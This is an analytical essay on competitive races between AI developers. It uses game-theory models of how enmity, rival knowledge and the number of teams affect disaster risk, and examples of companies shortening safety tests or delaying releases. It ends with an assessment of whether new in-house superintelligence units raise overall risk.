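- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ. This is how fast it could go without any precautions.
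- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s.
- The team with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI. It avoids disaster with probability s, and the other teams' precautions no longer matter.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is called enmity. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

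Suppose e is 1, team A has a capability of 2.6, team B has 2.0, and both know this. If A took every precaution, its score would be 1.6. B would then choose a safety level just under 0.4 to beat A, because it gains nothing from letting A win. A therefore cuts its own safety to 0.6. This gives A a score of 2.0, which B can match only by abandoning safety completely. A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

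If a third team, C, enters with a capability of 2.4, A's lead shrinks to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If C has 1.5, nothing changes, because C is too far behind to reduce A's lead. If C has 3.4, it leads by 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. So C raises the chance of disaster only if its capability is between 2.0 and 3.2, close enough to A's that whichever team leads has a smaller lead than A had before.

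Nobody knows in advance how capable a newcomer will be, so the next table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, with μ set at 4 and e at 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 8% | 11% | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 23% | 32% | 45% |

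Extra teams and more knowledge of rivals generally raise the risk, while lower enmity reduces it. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and all capabilities known, the risk is 12% for two teams and 17% for three. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calls the underlying problem a race to the bottom on safety. A windfall clause is a promise to give away part of any enormous profit, and it is meant to make winning less important.

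However, a third team can reduce the risk slightly if teams know only their own capability, enmity is very low and precautions slow a team down a lot. With μ at 1 and e at 0.1, the risk falls from 39% to 38%. Another team makes it more likely that the leading team is capable enough to win while taking some precautions, and at such low enmity this outweighs the extra competitive pressure.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes a single race with one winner, so a company can't release a dangerous system and learn from it within a few months. It treats safety research only as something that slows a team down, whereas real customers will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete their files. It also includes no authority that can punish a careless team.

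### Models that reach other conclusions

*To regulate or not* (2019) adds the chance that careless teams are caught. In each round, teams share a market in proportion to their speed. Careful teams pay for precautions, while careless teams are faster but earn nothing if caught. Suppose the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1 and careless teams are 1.5 times as fast.

With two careful teams, each earns 4/2 − 1 = 1. If one becomes careless and isn't caught, it takes 60% of the market, or 2.4. Carelessness is no longer profitable in that round once the chance of being caught reaches 58%. With three teams, each careful one earns only 0.33, while a single careless one could earn 1.71, so the chance of being caught must reach 81%. In this model, another entrant again makes caution harder to maintain, but enough outside checking can offset the pressure, so auditors and safety reports matter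 more as the number of developers grows.

More recent models suggest that expectations can decide the outcome. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a company that is always careful expects 59 points against another careful one. If it turned careless, it would expect 121.6 points multiplied by the probability that its carelessness does not ruin it. Both companies end up careless if the risk of ruin is below 51.5%, and both are careful if it is above 92.1%. Between these values either outcome is stable, because each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do. In that range, a public commitment that rivals believe could move both companies from careless to careful without leaving either worse off.

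*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and finds a similar middle range, where racing and going slowly can both be stable. Greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all favour going slowly. But the firms may race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

The experiment also found that falling behind drove players to take risks. Armstrong's model, in which a team far behind has no effect on the outcome, misses this problem. The finding is relevant to in-house units because most of them are behind.

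### What companies have done under pressure

Developers have shortened some of their tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work. Automation may explain part of the change, but it can't shorten a study of what people can do with a model over several weeks.

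Companies' safety rules also take competitors into account. OpenAI could relax its requirements because of a rival's release, but only after confirming that the danger had changed and announcing the adjustment publicly, and it would still have to keep its protection stronger than the rival's. Anthropic also cited less careful developers when it loosened its promise to pause. These clauses are the clearest evidence for the race models, since both companies have said in advance that a rival's behaviour could change their own. They're weaker evidence about in-house units, because neither developer names a platform company as the rival it has in mind.

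Some companies have held models back. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, but others had built similar models before the last stage. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but waited, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic may have delayed the race by a few months, but it gave up the chance to be first. Google had kept LaMDA private but abandoned its caution soon after ChatGPT appeared.

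A single company that waits can't hold the others back for long, and their success makes it less likely to wait again. But none of these cases shows that having more developers increased the pressure to release, and in Google's case the pressure came from one product by one lab.

### Whether another in-house unit makes AI less safe

A superintelligence unit inside a large technology company may intensify competition among AI developers because its parent company can spend tens of billions of dollars without raising new funding from investors. The company can therefore stay in a race that a start-up would have to leave. It also bids for the same researchers and chips as other developers, and each new model gives them a reason to release their next one sooner.

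However, while chips are scarce, dividing them among more teams may slow the leaders down, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't use the chips that Suleyman's team uses. SpaceX has done the opposite by renting its chips to stronger developers, which leaves fewer serious competitors but speeds up the ones at the front. In Armstrong's model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, but only if it uses the lead for safety, and SpaceX's contracts are not known to require that.

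People who welcome more units worry that a single company could control very powerful AI. Everyone else would then depend on that company's judgement and on its security against theft. Competing developers can also expose each other's failings. Meta and Microsoft, for example, have both published safety results for rivals' models alongside their own. A customer or regulator can ask why one company calls something impractical when another does it. But such comparisons are limited to what companies measure and publish, which for MAI-Thinking-1 didn't include dangerous capabilities.

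More developers also make it harder to agree on slowing down. Two companies might manage it informally, but six need rules and someone to enforce them. Under competition law, rivals who agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. Governments could solve this by setting the rules themselves or by clearly exempting safety agreements.

The platform companies differ in the risk they add. Google is usually within a few months of the best model and puts the most direct pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta is not far behind. Amazon's and Microsoft's own models are probably too weak to make the leaders cut corners on testing yet, though both companies already speed up frontier development by supplying the leaders with chips and money. Their in-house units are more likely to cut corners themselves while they try to catch up. Poor testing at these units matters less for now because stronger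 models are already on sale, but it will matter much more if one of the units reaches the frontier and keeps the testing habits it formed while it was behind.
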